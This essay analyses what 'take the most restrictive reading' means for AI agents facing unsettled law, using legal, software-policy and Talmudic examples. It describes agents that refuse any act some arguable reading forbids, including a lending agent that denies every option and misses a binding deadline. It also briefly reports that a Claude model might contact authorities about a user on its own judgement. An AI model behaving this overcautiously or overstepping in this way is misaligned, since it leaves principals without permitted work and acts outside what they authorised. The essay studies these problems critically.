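# Comparing legal risk across competing readings of a law: when "the most restrictive reading" is undefined

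## What it means to take the most restrictive reading

Laws often leave room for more than one interpretation, and people may have to act before a court has settled which is correct. They are commonly advised to follow the most restrictive interpretation, which means acting as though the law forbids whatever it might plausibly forbid. Lawyers give companies this advice, and companies have begun to write it into the instructions of AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. The advice assumes that interpretations can be ranked from lax to strict. Some can, but others differ in who would be liable for a mistake, how heavy the penalty is and who else gets hurt, and then it is unclear which is the most restrictive.

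Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an instruction of this kind in 2026. Its product announcement of May 12, *Claude for the legal industry*, introduced twelve plugins, each a package of instructions that fits Claude to one kind of legal work. The plugin for AI governance sorts a company's proposed uses of AI into approved, conditional and not approved. Under *use-case-triage*, the file that governs this sorting, the agent must check each proposal against every legal regime on the company's list and give a proposal that crosses jurisdictions "the strictest applicable treatment, not the most convenient one". For example, a company's own policy may place a tool that ranks job applicants in the standard tier, while New York City requires a bias audit if the tool affects hiring decisions about the city's residents. The agent should then insist on the audit.

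Advice on recording calls and meetings follows the same pattern. US federal law lets a person record a conversation if one participant consents. The law firm Reed Smith lists thirteen states that generally require everyone's consent as of 2025. For meetings with participants in different states, it recommends "the most conservative approach", which is to ask everyone. Thoughtly and Synthflow, which sell AI voice agents, tell customers to follow the stricter state's law when a call crosses state lines, because courts have disagreed about which state's law governs. Neither seller is a neutral authority on the law, but their advice can be checked without trusting them, since a company that has everyone's consent also has one participant's consent and so complies whichever rule a court applies.

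### Agents, principals and readings

Some definitions of an AI agent are stricter than others. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert, but concedes that legislation would need a less demanding test. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes a looser description, which covers systems that pursue complex goals, plan independently and act directly on the world. The looser description is enough here, since the consent rules already apply to a modest agent that books meetings and records them.

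The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as an employer whose meeting it records. The developer is the company that built the AI system, and it may be liable separately from the principal. A third party is anyone else the act affects, such as a customer who did not know that the recorder was on.

Law is unsettled when at least two readings of it are seriously arguable and no binding authority has chosen between them. Michigan is an example. It has a statute that requires all participants to consent to a recording. On one reading, this rule applies to everyone, including participants. On the other, it applies only to outsiders who listen in, so a participant may record without telling anyone. Thoughtly reports that Michigan courts have taken the second view, but Reed Smith still lists Michigan as an all-party state, with a note that the law there is unsettled.

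A reading is one arguable interpretation of a legal rule, stated precisely enough to determine which acts it permits and who is liable for a breach. The two Michigan interpretations do not yet meet this definition, because they leave open whether the employee who started the recorder, the employer or the software maker would be liable for an unlawful recording. They can still be compared by the acts they permit. The all-party reading permits the agent to leave the recorder off, or to record with everyone's consent. The eavesdropper reading permits both of these, and also recording with only one participant's consent. Reading A is stricter than reading B when B permits every act that A permits and at least one more, so the all-party reading is stricter.

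Anthropic's instruction and most of the recording advice are about choosing between the laws of different places, while with unsettled law the choice is between readings of one law. In both cases, the agent has several lists of permitted acts and does not know which one a court will hold it to.

### Law-following AI and its open question

The problem matters most for agents whose designers want them to take the law seriously in its own right. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to take illegal actions for them. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which treats the law purely as an obstacle or a tool and will break it when that benefits the principal. If the principal would have to pay for the agent's wrongs, a henchman has a reason to avoid them, especially those that are easy to detect and trace. A law-following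 agent should refuse to break the law even when nobody is likely to find out.

An agent can refuse illegal acts only if it can tell which acts are illegal, but O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that "it is not always clear what the law requires" and include the problem in their research agenda. The agent could rely on its own legal judgement, but it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions and, if it readily acted on them, threaten the stability of the legal order. Alternatively, it could act on a prediction of what a court would decide.

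O'Keefe and colleagues ask separately whether such an agent should ever be able to take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. They answer that it probably should, at least for some laws. People do not generally expect perfect compliance with every law, in part because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts. O'Keefe and colleagues add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Courts often get to choose between two readings only because somebody has acted on the more permissive one and ended up in a dispute.

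An instruction always to take the most restrictive reading fits poorly with this answer. An agent that obeyed it strictly would refuse any act that any seriously arguable reading forbids, even where that reading is much the weaker one. The workshop proceedings give a reason to worry about such strictness. Participants discussed research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the European Union's data protection law. The concern was that rules regulators seldom enforce would begin to have effects that legislators never intended. Agents that always followed the strictest reading would add to this problem, because they would hold their principals to prohibitions that may not exist.

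The instruction also leaves open which readings to consider. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building AI systems that act in accordance with law, and treats the method of interpretation as a design decision. A textualist, who interprets a statute by its words, and a purposivist, who interprets it by its aim, may disagree about whether a given reading is arguable at all, and therefore about which arguable reading is the most restrictive.

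### Where caution is a scale

Taking the most restrictive reading often works well. For example, a driver might come to a roadworks sign that sets a limit of 30 on a road where the limit is normally 50. It is Sunday, and no one is working. The lower limit could apply for as long as the sign is up, or only while people are working. A driver who stays under 30 complies with both readings.

Deadlines work the same way. Suppose a court's rules allow 30 days to challenge a final order and 10 days to challenge a procedural one, and a particular order could arguably be either. A lawyer who files on the eighth day meets the deadline under either reading.

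The instruction works in these cases because several conditions happen to hold at once. The 50 reading allows every speed that the 30 reading allows. The driver pays the fine under either reading, so the choice does not shift a loss from one person to another. Slower driving is no worse for a worker who might still be on the road. Caution takes only a few minutes of the driver's time and gives the lawyer a busier week. Nobody has to decide which consideration matters most, because the only advantage of the higher speed is the few minutes it saves.

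If the ordinary rule for that road also set a minimum speed of 40, the first reading would permit speeds up to 30 and the second only speeds between 40 and 50, so no speed would satisfy both. Caution can also lead to errors. Anthropic's triage file treats the wrong rejection of a proposed use as "also a consequential error", so before the agent issues a flat refusal to someone who is not a lawyer, it must ask whether an attorney has reviewed the matter, just as it must before an approval. Under *Identifying, Resolving & Documenting Conflicting Positions*, a set of compliance documentation for AI systems in the European Union, an organisation that receives conflicting guidance from national authorities adopts the more conservative interpretation unless that would conflict with a third authority's guidance or prove technically impossible. These exceptions are sensible, and they imply that the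 conservative interpretation is not always safe to follow.

The most restrictive speed limit or deadline is easy to identify because speed limits and deadlines each form a scale, where for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie. A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Consistent means, among other things, that if one item ranks below a second and the second below a third, the first also ranks below the third.

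To illustrate the difference, suppose one parcel counts as easier to carry than another only if it is no heavier and no bulkier, and is either lighter or less bulky. Here are three parcels, with the postage a courier would charge under two price lists.

| Parcel | Weight | Size | Price at €1 per kg and €0.10 per litre | Price at €1 per kg and €0.05 per litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 2 kg | 10 litres | €3.00 | €2.50 |
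| Duvet | 5 kg | 40 litres | €9.00 | €7.00 |
| Dumbbell | 8 kg | 5 litres | €8.50 | €8.25 |

The books are lighter and smaller than the duvet, so they are easier to carry. The dumbbell is smaller than both but heavier, so it is incomparable with either. Weight or volume alone would rank all three, but the two together give only a partial order.

The courier still has to charge something, and each price list turns the partial order into a single scale. The duvet costs more than the dumbbell on the first list and less on the second, because the courier has changed how much a litre counts against a kilogram. The books cost less than the duvet on both lists, and would on any list that charged for kilograms and litres, since they are lighter and smaller. Legal caution raises the same issue when an agent has to weigh a fine for its principal against an injury to a stranger, and the law doesn't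 set a rate for comparing them.

### Three meanings of "restrictive"

People who ask for the most restrictive reading may want the reading that allows the fewest acts, the course that brings the least exposure to sanctions, or the course that does the least harm to others. With the roadworks sign, all three lead to driving at 28. In other cases, they can easily lead to different choices.

Suppose a counselling service uses an AI agent to answer messages, and a client writes that he intends to injure a named neighbour. A statute protects the confidentiality of such messages, but it is unsettled whether it contains an exception for warning a person in danger. The agent may keep silent under either reading, but may warn the neighbour only if the exception exists. The reading without the exception is therefore stricter, and an agent that follows it does not warn the neighbour.

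Silence is lawful under both readings of the confidentiality statute, so it carries the least exposure under that statute. But if the neighbour could sue the service for failing to warn of an injury, the service would face a possible penalty for speaking and a possible damages claim for keeping silent. Which is worse depends on the amounts and on how likely each is. It may also depend on whose exposure is in question, because the neighbour might sue the developer as well. An AI henchman would consider only the service's exposure. In terms of harm to others, silence leaves the neighbour in danger, while a warning violates the client's privacy and may damage his trust in the service. Most people who care about the neighbour would want the warning.

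An agent told only to "take the most restrictive reading" can't tell from the instruction which of these its author meant. Often it makes no difference. To find out, the agent lists the readings and the acts each one permits. For each act, it records the possible losses, noting separately who would bear them, what kind of sanction or harm is involved and how likely it is. It then checks whether one act is at least as good as every other on each entry and better on at least one. If so, the agent can take that act without resolving what "restrictive" means. If not, someone has to add a ranking that isn't in the law, by putting numbers on the losses or deciding which concerns come first, or else choose among the remaining acts another way, such as by asking the principal or a lawyer.

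## Listing the readings and the acts each one permits

To compare readings, an agent can draw up a table with a row for each act open to it and a column for each arguable reading, and mark "yes" or "no" for whether the reading permits the act. The acts marked "yes" in a column make up that reading's permitted set, and any act outside the set breaches the law under that reading. The table also needs a row for doing nothing, because some laws require people to act.

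Suppose a park sign reads "Cycling on the lake path only before 10". It could mean that bikes may not use the lake path after ten, while the other paths stay open to them all day. It could mean that cyclists must keep to the lake path until ten and may ride anywhere afterwards. Or it could mean that people may cycle only on the lake path and only before ten.

| Act | Lake path closes to bikes at ten | Bikes must keep to the lake path until ten | Lake path before ten, nowhere else |
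|---|---|---|---|
| Ride the lake path at nine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ride the lake path at eleven | No | Yes | No |
| Ride another path at nine | Yes | No | No |
| Ride another path at eleven | Yes | Yes | No |
| Don't ride | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Lake path before ten, nowhere else" is the strictest reading, and a cyclist who follows it can't breach the others because both acts it permits also appear in the other two columns. For any law, if one permitted set contains at least one act and lies inside all the others, anyone who stays within it breaches none of the readings on the list. The other sets don't have to lie inside one another, and here they don't.

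Now suppose the council announces that the other paths are open to bikes for at least part of the day, which rules out the strictest reading. Neither of the remaining two is stricter, since each permits something the other forbids. One permits riding on another path at nine, and the other permits riding on the lake path at eleven. Each permits four of the five acts, but that count would change if riding at eleven and riding at noon were listed as separate acts. The cyclist can still comply with both readings by using the lake path until ten and another path afterwards. But nobody thinks the sign tells cyclists to switch paths at ten, so that rule is not one of the readings, and there is no "most restrictive reading" for her to take.

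### Age in a lending decision

An invented lending statute shows the other ways a strictest reading can fail to exist. It requires an automated credit decision to disregard the applicant's age and to take account of any fall in income foreseeable during the loan. It makes "the operator of the system" liable for a breach. A further clause, whose meaning nobody disputes, gives lenders thirty days to answer each application.

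A lender uses an AI agent to process applications, with a scoring system that it bought from a developer. A woman of 61 asks for a ten-year loan, and her income will fall when she retires. Lawyers might defend at least three readings:

- Reading 1: The agent may never use age. The duty to consider a fall in income covers only falls that have nothing to do with age, such as the end of a fixed-term contract.
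- Reading 2: The agent must use age where income will fall at retirement, because the duty to consider the fall is an exception to the ban. In all other cases the ban stands.
- Reading 3: The ban is the same as in Reading 1, but "the operator" is the developer, which runs the scoring system, so the developer is liable instead of the lender.

The agent can score the woman using her age, score her without it, or refer the case to a human underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications. Referral complies with all three readings because the statute covers only automated decisions, but leaving her application unanswered complies with none.

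| Act | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use age | No | Yes | No |
| Ignore age | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refer to an underwriter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave unanswered | No | No | No |
| Who is liable | Lender | Lender | Developer |

An agent can't follow an instruction to take the stricter of Readings 1 and 2, because each permits an act that the other forbids. Reading 1 may sound stricter because it is a ban, and someone worried about discrimination would probably call it the cautious choice. Someone worried about people borrowing money they can't repay would probably say the same of Reading 2. Referring older applicants to a human is the only act that both readings permit, but, as in the park example, no reading requires it.

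If the lender has no underwriters, Reading 1 requires the agent to ignore the woman's age and Reading 2 requires it to use her age, so the two readings no longer permit any act in common. Doing nothing also breaches at least one of them.

Readings 1 and 3 permit the same acts, so neither is stricter. The lender would still much prefer Reading 3 to be correct, and the developer would prefer Reading 1. The lists of permitted acts don't show this difference, so the table needs the extra row on liability. How much each party would lose is a separate question.

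The table also depends on the facts. If a man of 35 asks for a five-year loan, Reading 2 no longer requires the agent to use age, and ignoring age complies with all three readings. The agent therefore has to check which reading of the statute is strictest for each kind of case.

### Doing what every reading allows

A lawyer might reply that the agent doesn't need to rank the readings and should instead do something that every reading allows. This is probably what many people mean by "take the most restrictive reading". The reply is strong because the agent doesn't have to estimate which reading a court would adopt, or judge whether discrimination is worse than imprudent lending. When a strictest reading exists, it allows exactly the acts that every reading allows, so the broader rule gives the same result. When none exists, the rule often still works. The cyclist can use it to decide when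 to change paths, and the lender can follow it by calling in an underwriter.

As the lender without underwriters shows, there may be no such act. The rule also protects the agent only against the readings on its list. Suppose the agent refers the 61-year-old because of her age, and she waits a week for an answer that a younger applicant gets in seconds. A court might adopt a reading that was not on the list, Reading 4, and find that the choice to refer her was itself an automated decision that used her age. Under Reading 4, the agent may only ignore her age, which Reading 2 forbids.

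Adding a reading to the table can never increase the number of acts that every reading permits, and it may leave none. In that case, adding another act to the table can help. For example, the lender could comply with Reading 4 as well by sending every applicant to an underwriter, whatever their age, though it would then have little use for its scoring system.

### "Deny overrides" in software

Programmers have a standard version of this rule. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the industry standards body OASIS, defines a language for rules about who may do what with a computer resource. When somebody asks to open a medical record, for instance, the software checks the request against the rules. Each rule returns "Permit" or "Deny", "NotApplicable" if it doesn't cover the request, or "Indeterminate" if there is an error. The patient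 and the hospital may have written different rules, so the policy has to name a method for combining the results.

One of these methods is deny-overrides, in which a single "Deny" overrides every other result. If no rule produces a "Deny" or an error, one "Permit" is enough. A rule that doesn't cover the request therefore doesn't block it, just as a reading that places no restriction on an act permits it. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has issued a later version of the language, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024).

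AI agents now run under the same method. In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that enforces policies on them. Microsoft's *Chapter 4*, part of the toolkit's tutorial, works through a disagreement between two teams. A company's security team bars all agents from sending email, while its customer support team allows its own agent to do so, because emailing customers is the agent's entire job. The toolkit offers four ways to resolve the conflict:

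| Strategy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Deny | One policy denies the email |
| Allow overrides | Allow | One policy allows the email |
| Highest priority first | Deny | Both rules have priority 90, and the security team's comes first in the list |
| Most specific wins | Allow | The support team's policy covers fewer agents |

Microsoft calls deny-overrides "the safest option", because no team can override a company-wide block, and calls the choice of strategy "a business decision". For a single act, deny-overrides always gives a clear answer, because the only options are to allow or refuse, and refusing is stricter. But deny-overrides is safe only if no law requires the act. If the law required the company to email customers about a dangerous product, the security team's veto would stop the support agent from complying.

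In the lending case, suppose the lender has no underwriters and puts Readings 1 and 2 into such a system as two policies. The agent proposes to use the woman's age, and the policy for Reading 1 returns "Deny". It then proposes to ignore her age, and the policy for Reading 2 does the same. With nothing left to propose, the agent stops, and thirty days later the lender has broken the one clause that nobody disputes. The toolkit does not flag this breach because, as Microsoft explains, it intercepts an agent's actions before they execute, and here there is no action to intercept.

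The OASIS standard's term "obligation" is misleading here, because it means an operation that the software must carry out when it enforces a decision about a request. If nobody makes a request, no obligation arises. Programmers could get round this by treating "leave the application unanswered" as a request. Deny-overrides would then return "Deny" for that request too, and the agent would have four acts on its list and a "Deny" for each of the three it can perform.

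### One definition, two rules

The rabbis of the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, argued about how to combine strict rulings. Hadran's *Eruvin 6*, an online text with translation from the tractate on Sabbath boundaries, includes an early teaching about the schools of Shammai and Hillel, which disagreed on many points of law. According to this teaching, a person who picks the lenient rulings of both schools is wicked, and a person who picks the strict rulings of both is the fool in Ecclesiastes who "walks in darkness". It holds that people should follow one school, in both its lenient and its strict rulings.

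On the next page, also translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, Rav Sheizvi limits this to stringencies that contradict each other. His example is a spine with missing vertebrae. Under the laws of purity, a corpse's spine makes everything under the same roof impure unless the spine is deficient. The school of Hillel held that one missing vertebra makes it deficient, and the school of Shammai held that it takes two. Shmuel, a Babylonian authority, ruled that the same definition applies to animals, which people may not eat if the spine is deficient.

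| One vertebra missing | School of Hillel: deficient | School of Shammai: not deficient |
|---|---|---|
| Human corpse | Room stays pure (lenient) | Room becomes impure (strict) |
| Slaughtered animal | Eating it is forbidden (strict) | Eating it is allowed (lenient) |

Neither school is stricter overall, because the definition that is strict about meat is lenient about corpses. Somebody who treats the room as impure and refuses the meat breaks neither school's rules, but his reasoning is mistaken. *Eruvin 2* (Newman, 2013) reports an explanation by the medieval commentator Rashi that the schools were having one argument with two consequences, so a person who is strict about both contradicts himself.

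An AI agent could list the readings and the acts each one permits when one legal definition governs several duties. A company can give a courier the paid leave of an employee and the freedom of a contractor to turn down jobs. But it can't file a form that classes the courier as both, so doing what every reading allows works only while nobody has to say which reading is correct.

Rabbi Akiva picked a citron on a date that one school counted in the new year for trees and another counted in the old year. The two years called for different tithes, and he set aside both. The Talmud explains that he did this because he followed Hillel's school but was unsure which date it had named, not because he was combining the schools' stringencies. An agent facing unsettled law is similarly unsure, which is a good argument for letting it keep to the acts that every reading permits, even if nobody holds that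 combined position. This worked for Rabbi Akiva because neither date made the other tithe unlawful.

In the same discussion, combining two authorities' strict answers produced a requirement that neither of them would have imposed. The residents of Neharde'a, a town in Babylonia, wanted to carry things on the Sabbath in an L-shaped alley, and had to mark off its ends. Rav classed an L-shaped alley as open at both ends, but for open alleys he accepted a frame shaped like a doorway. Shmuel required a real door for an open alley, but classed an L-shaped one as closed on one side, which needed only a post or a beam. The residents had to install doors because the ruling combined Rav's strict answer about the alley's shape with Shmuel's strict answer about what an open alley needs. Rav Sheizvi accepted this, since the two answers don't contradict each other. Another rabbi attributed the doors to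 Rav's own practice of not teaching his lenient view in public.

An agent that breaks a legal question into parts and takes the strictest answer to each can similarly end up with a rule stricter than any reading on its list. To avoid this, it should put one person's complete answer in each column of its table, from the words of the law to the acts it permits. By that comparison, Rav's reading is the stricter one for this alley, and the residents could have put up frames.

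### Whether models find the same readings

All this assumes that the agent can list the arguable readings. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how far language models agree when they apply the same written rule. They took 56 rules from the published constitution of Claude, the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training its models, and reworded them as direct requirements. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether chatbots' responses in real conversations with users complied with the rules. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations from a random sample of 5,000, and applied the five rules that caused the most disagreement to the full sample.

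For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One requires a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit".

In a blog post about their study, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues give an example of how widely readings of a rule can differ. Anthropic reported that a Claude model might try to contact the authorities if it concluded that a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking clinical trial results. One rule in Claude's constitution favours responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". Claude could comply with a narrow reading of this rule by refusing to help with the fraud, but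 a broad reading might require it to report the user. Nadeem and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation of the behaviour.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from uncertainty about whether a rule imposes a duty or only a prohibition. In a second experiment, He and colleagues had one model judge responses under twelve interpretive instructions, most of them modelled on the principles that judges use to read statutes. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where all twelve versions agree, to 1, where they split evenly. A rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty scored 0.265. When they reworded it to prohibit promoting or condoning those things, the score fell to 0.027. A likely reason is that a response unrelated to cruelty, such as a soup recipe, neither condones it nor opposes it. Three of the five rules they rewrote changed from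 a duty to a prohibition in this way.

He and colleagues found that giving all five models the same interpretive instruction usually reduced disagreement among them, though the effect varied from rule to rule. This agreement may be a drawback for an agent that has to list the arguable readings. If every model is told to read a statute narrowly, the list will omit the broad reading, which a court may still adopt.

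The study is indirect evidence about law. The rules were a developer's principles, not statutes, and He and colleagues note that many such principles are too vague to meet the standards of legal drafting. Statutes also come with court decisions that rule some readings out, so models might agree more about statutes. The models were asked only for verdicts, not for lists of readings, and two models could reach different verdicts because one misread the conversation. Still, models that apply a rule so differently are unlikely to produce the same list of readings.

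An agent could combine lists of readings from several models. It would then be less likely to miss something like Reading 4 in the lending case, but more likely to be left with no act that every reading allows. Someone has to judge how plausible a reading must be to get a column, and the definition of "arguable" doesn't settle this.

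## Recording who would bear the loss

The table for the lending case showed who would be liable under each reading, but it left out the applicant. She can lose whichever reading is correct, even if nobody is liable to her. The lender might give her a loan she can't repay after she retires, or refuse her one she could have repaid.

The bearer of a loss is the party it falls on. A loss profile lists the losses an act could bring, separated by bearer, kind of sanction and likelihood. In the lending case, Reading 1 forbids the agent to use the woman's age, Reading 2 requires it to, and Reading 3 repeats Reading 1's ban but makes the developer liable instead of the lender.

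| Bearer | If the agent uses her age | If the agent ignores her age |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Liable if Reading 1 is correct | Liable if Reading 2 is correct |
| Developer | Liable if Reading 3 is correct | Not liable under any of the three |
| Applicant | May miss out on a loan she could have repaid | May get a loan she can't repay |

Ignoring the applicant's age is the cautious choice for the developer. The lender risks liability either way. For the applicant, the cautious choice depends on her pension and savings, which don't affect how a court reads the statute. An agent told to be cautious therefore needs to know whose risk to reduce.

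### Who is liable for an AI agent's acts

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent who spends $150 on a delivery when the principal allowed only $100 may have to pay the other $50. Nobody can fine or sue a software agent, so any loss it causes falls on the user who gave the instruction, the business that deployed it, the developer that built it or the person it harmed. The principal may be the user, as when a shopper sends out her own agent, or the business, as when an airline uses an agent to answer its customers' questions.

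In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him. Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, which was contrary to the airline's policy. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no occasion to divide the loss between the airline and the chatbot's maker, since the maker was not a party.

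California has since barred a similar argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The legislature passed the rule as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that the legislature was concerned because AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, while traditional tests of liability depend on foresight and blame.

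Section 1714.46 does not determine who pays. A defendant may still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. In the lending case, the developer could blame the way the lender set the system up, and the lender could blame the system. An agent in California can therefore record that both could be liable, but not each one's share of the loss.

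The European Union has made the developer's position clearer for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A person harmed by a defect does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The deploying business may count as a manufacturer too. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that liability extends to companies that sell a product under their own brand or substantially modify it. A bank that puts its own name on another company's agent could therefore be liable as though it had built the agent.

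The Directive protects only human beings, and only against some losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or loss of data, such as family photographs, unless the property or data is for professional use. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. The Directive would therefore not help Jake Moffatt recover his fare, or help the applicant if the lender refused her because of her age. Other laws might, but if none does, the victim bears the loss.

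ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade press, gives an example of a loss outside the Directive. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting financial loss. Here the user is both the principal and the bearer of the loss.

An agent should also record the place and the date, because an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company in a state that hasn't yet passed its own law to implement it. The Directive covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put it into national law, and that twelve other states had drafts. Ireland had still not published a draft on December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

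Other rules are still proposals. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the UK government, opened a consultation in October on treating AI systems as products. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it.

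Contracts then move losses between the developer and the deploying business. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes terms under which the supplier provides the agent "as is", covers at most certain third-party intellectual property claims, excludes indirect losses, and caps its total liability at the fees the customer paid. Under such a cap, an airline that paid €5,000 for a chatbot could recover at most €5,000, however many passengers the chatbot misled. The briefing doesn't cite particular contracts, so it doesn't show how common these terms are, but it does give a business reason to check its own.

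A contract between the airline and its supplier doesn't bind the passengers, who never signed it. They can still sue the airline, and ActuIA notes that under the Directive no contract term can defeat a victim's claim. The loss profile therefore needs to show both who owes the third party compensation and who ends up paying it.

The payer may also be an insurer. Since September 30, people in Italy harmed by an AI system can sue the liability insurer directly, and a court will presume that the system caused the harm unless the defendant rebuts it, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants at their workshop doubted that insurers would make AI safer, because cyber insurance does not seem to have done much for security. They leave open how the law should divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, but they suggest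 it would be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible if an agent used criminal means to carry out an innocent command. If the principal doesn't pay in full, the rest of the loss falls on the developer or the victim.

### Rules that name the person to protect

Some laws require people to follow the stricter of two rules. Such laws work well when they also name the person the strictness is meant to protect. One example is the US federal medical privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A state privacy law that conflicts with these rules prevails if it is "more stringent".

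Section 160.202 of the regulations defines "more stringent" with six tests. A state law is more stringent if it restricts a disclosure that the federal rules would permit, unless the disclosure is to the patient or to federal officials checking compliance. It is also more stringent if it gives patients greater access to their own records, or more information about how others use those records. Under the last test, which covers anything else, a state law is more stringent if it gives the patient greater privacy protection than the federal rules do.

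These tests depend on whom a prohibition works against, not just on how much is prohibited. Suppose a state forbade hospitals to show patients their own test results. That law would be stricter on hospitals than a federal rule that allowed the disclosure, but it would not be more stringent under HIPAA, because the prohibition works against the patient.

The definition gives a clear answer even in the case of the counselling client who threatened his neighbour. The federal rules allow a provider to warn the target of a serious and imminent threat. A state confidentiality law without that exception is more stringent because it restricts a disclosure the federal rules permit, so a provider in that state must keep silent. The answer is clear only because the definition leaves out the risk to the neighbour.

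European law requires a similar comparison to protect employees. Under Article 8 of the Rome I Regulation, which determines which country's law governs a contract, an employer and an employee may choose any country's law. But their choice can't deprive the employee of protections that a contract couldn't remove under the law that would otherwise apply, usually that of the country where the employee works.

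The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule in *Gruber Logistics* (2021), which concerned lorry drivers who had Romanian contracts but claimed the higher minimum wages of countries where they worked. It held that the national court must compare the protection under the chosen law with that under the law that would govern without that choice, and apply the second law's mandatory rules if they protect the employee better. The comparison does not consider the employer's preference for the lower wage.

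Even after one protected person is named, it can be unclear which law protects that person better. One country's law might give a dismissed employee longer notice, and another's a larger severance payment. Lawyers disagree about whether to compare single rules, groups of related rules or each law as a whole. If the court compares single rules, she may collect the longer notice from one country and the larger payment from the other, which is more than either legislature intended. Combining rules can also leave people with a heavier burden than either source imposed, as when the residents of Neharde'a combined two rabbis' strict answers and had to install doors.

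### When protecting one party exposes another

An instruction to choose the highest protection is unclear when the law protects people on both sides. Joseph Weiler, a scholar of European law, makes this objection in *The Constitution of Europe* (1999). He was responding to a proposal that European judges should measure the acts of European institutions against the highest standard of fundamental rights found in any member state. He argues that defining a right already means striking a balance between the person who holds it and everyone else. For example, a country that gives landowners strong protection against regulation leaves the public with less power to control how they use their land. If a court applied that country's standard across Europe, landowners would get the highest protection at the expense of their neighbours, who would get the lowest.

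The state usually acts on behalf of other people. For example, a planning rule may exist to keep a river clean for the villages downstream, whose residents may have a right to health. Defending the proposal by limiting it to individuals' rights against the state, on the grounds that most governments can protect themselves, could therefore overlook these people's interests.

The Court of Justice considered a version of this question in *Melloni* (C-399/11, 2013). An Italian court had sentenced Stefano Melloni to ten years in prison for bankruptcy fraud after a trial that he knew about but did not attend, and in which his lawyers defended him. Police arrested him in Spain, and Italy asked for his return. The Spanish constitution, as Spain's courts had interpreted it, allowed his surrender only if he could have the conviction reviewed in Italy, while the EU's rules on arrest warrants imposed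 no such condition in his situation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that nothing in it restricts the rights recognised in national constitutions. The Spanish Constitutional Court asked whether Spain could therefore apply its own, more protective standard.

The Court of Justice answered that it could not. A member state may apply a higher national standard only if this does not compromise the primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law, and the member states had already agreed on a common standard for trials in the defendant's absence. This reason differs from Weiler's because it concerns who sets the standard, not who gains from it. The facts still illustrate his point, since Spain's condition would have protected Melloni but might have left his sentence unserved, to the detriment of Italy and of the creditors whom bankruptcy laws protect.

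The same difficulty affects *in dubio mitius* (Latin for "when in doubt, the milder"), an old maxim that a court facing an ambiguous treaty should choose the meaning that is less onerous for the state that took on the obligation. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization relied on it in *EC–Hormones* (1998), a dispute over Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A treaty required members to base their food safety measures on international standards, and the panel that first heard the case had held that the measures must conform to those standards. The Appellate Body rejected this reading because it would not lightly assume that sovereign states meant to impose the more onerous obligation on themselves. Europe still lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

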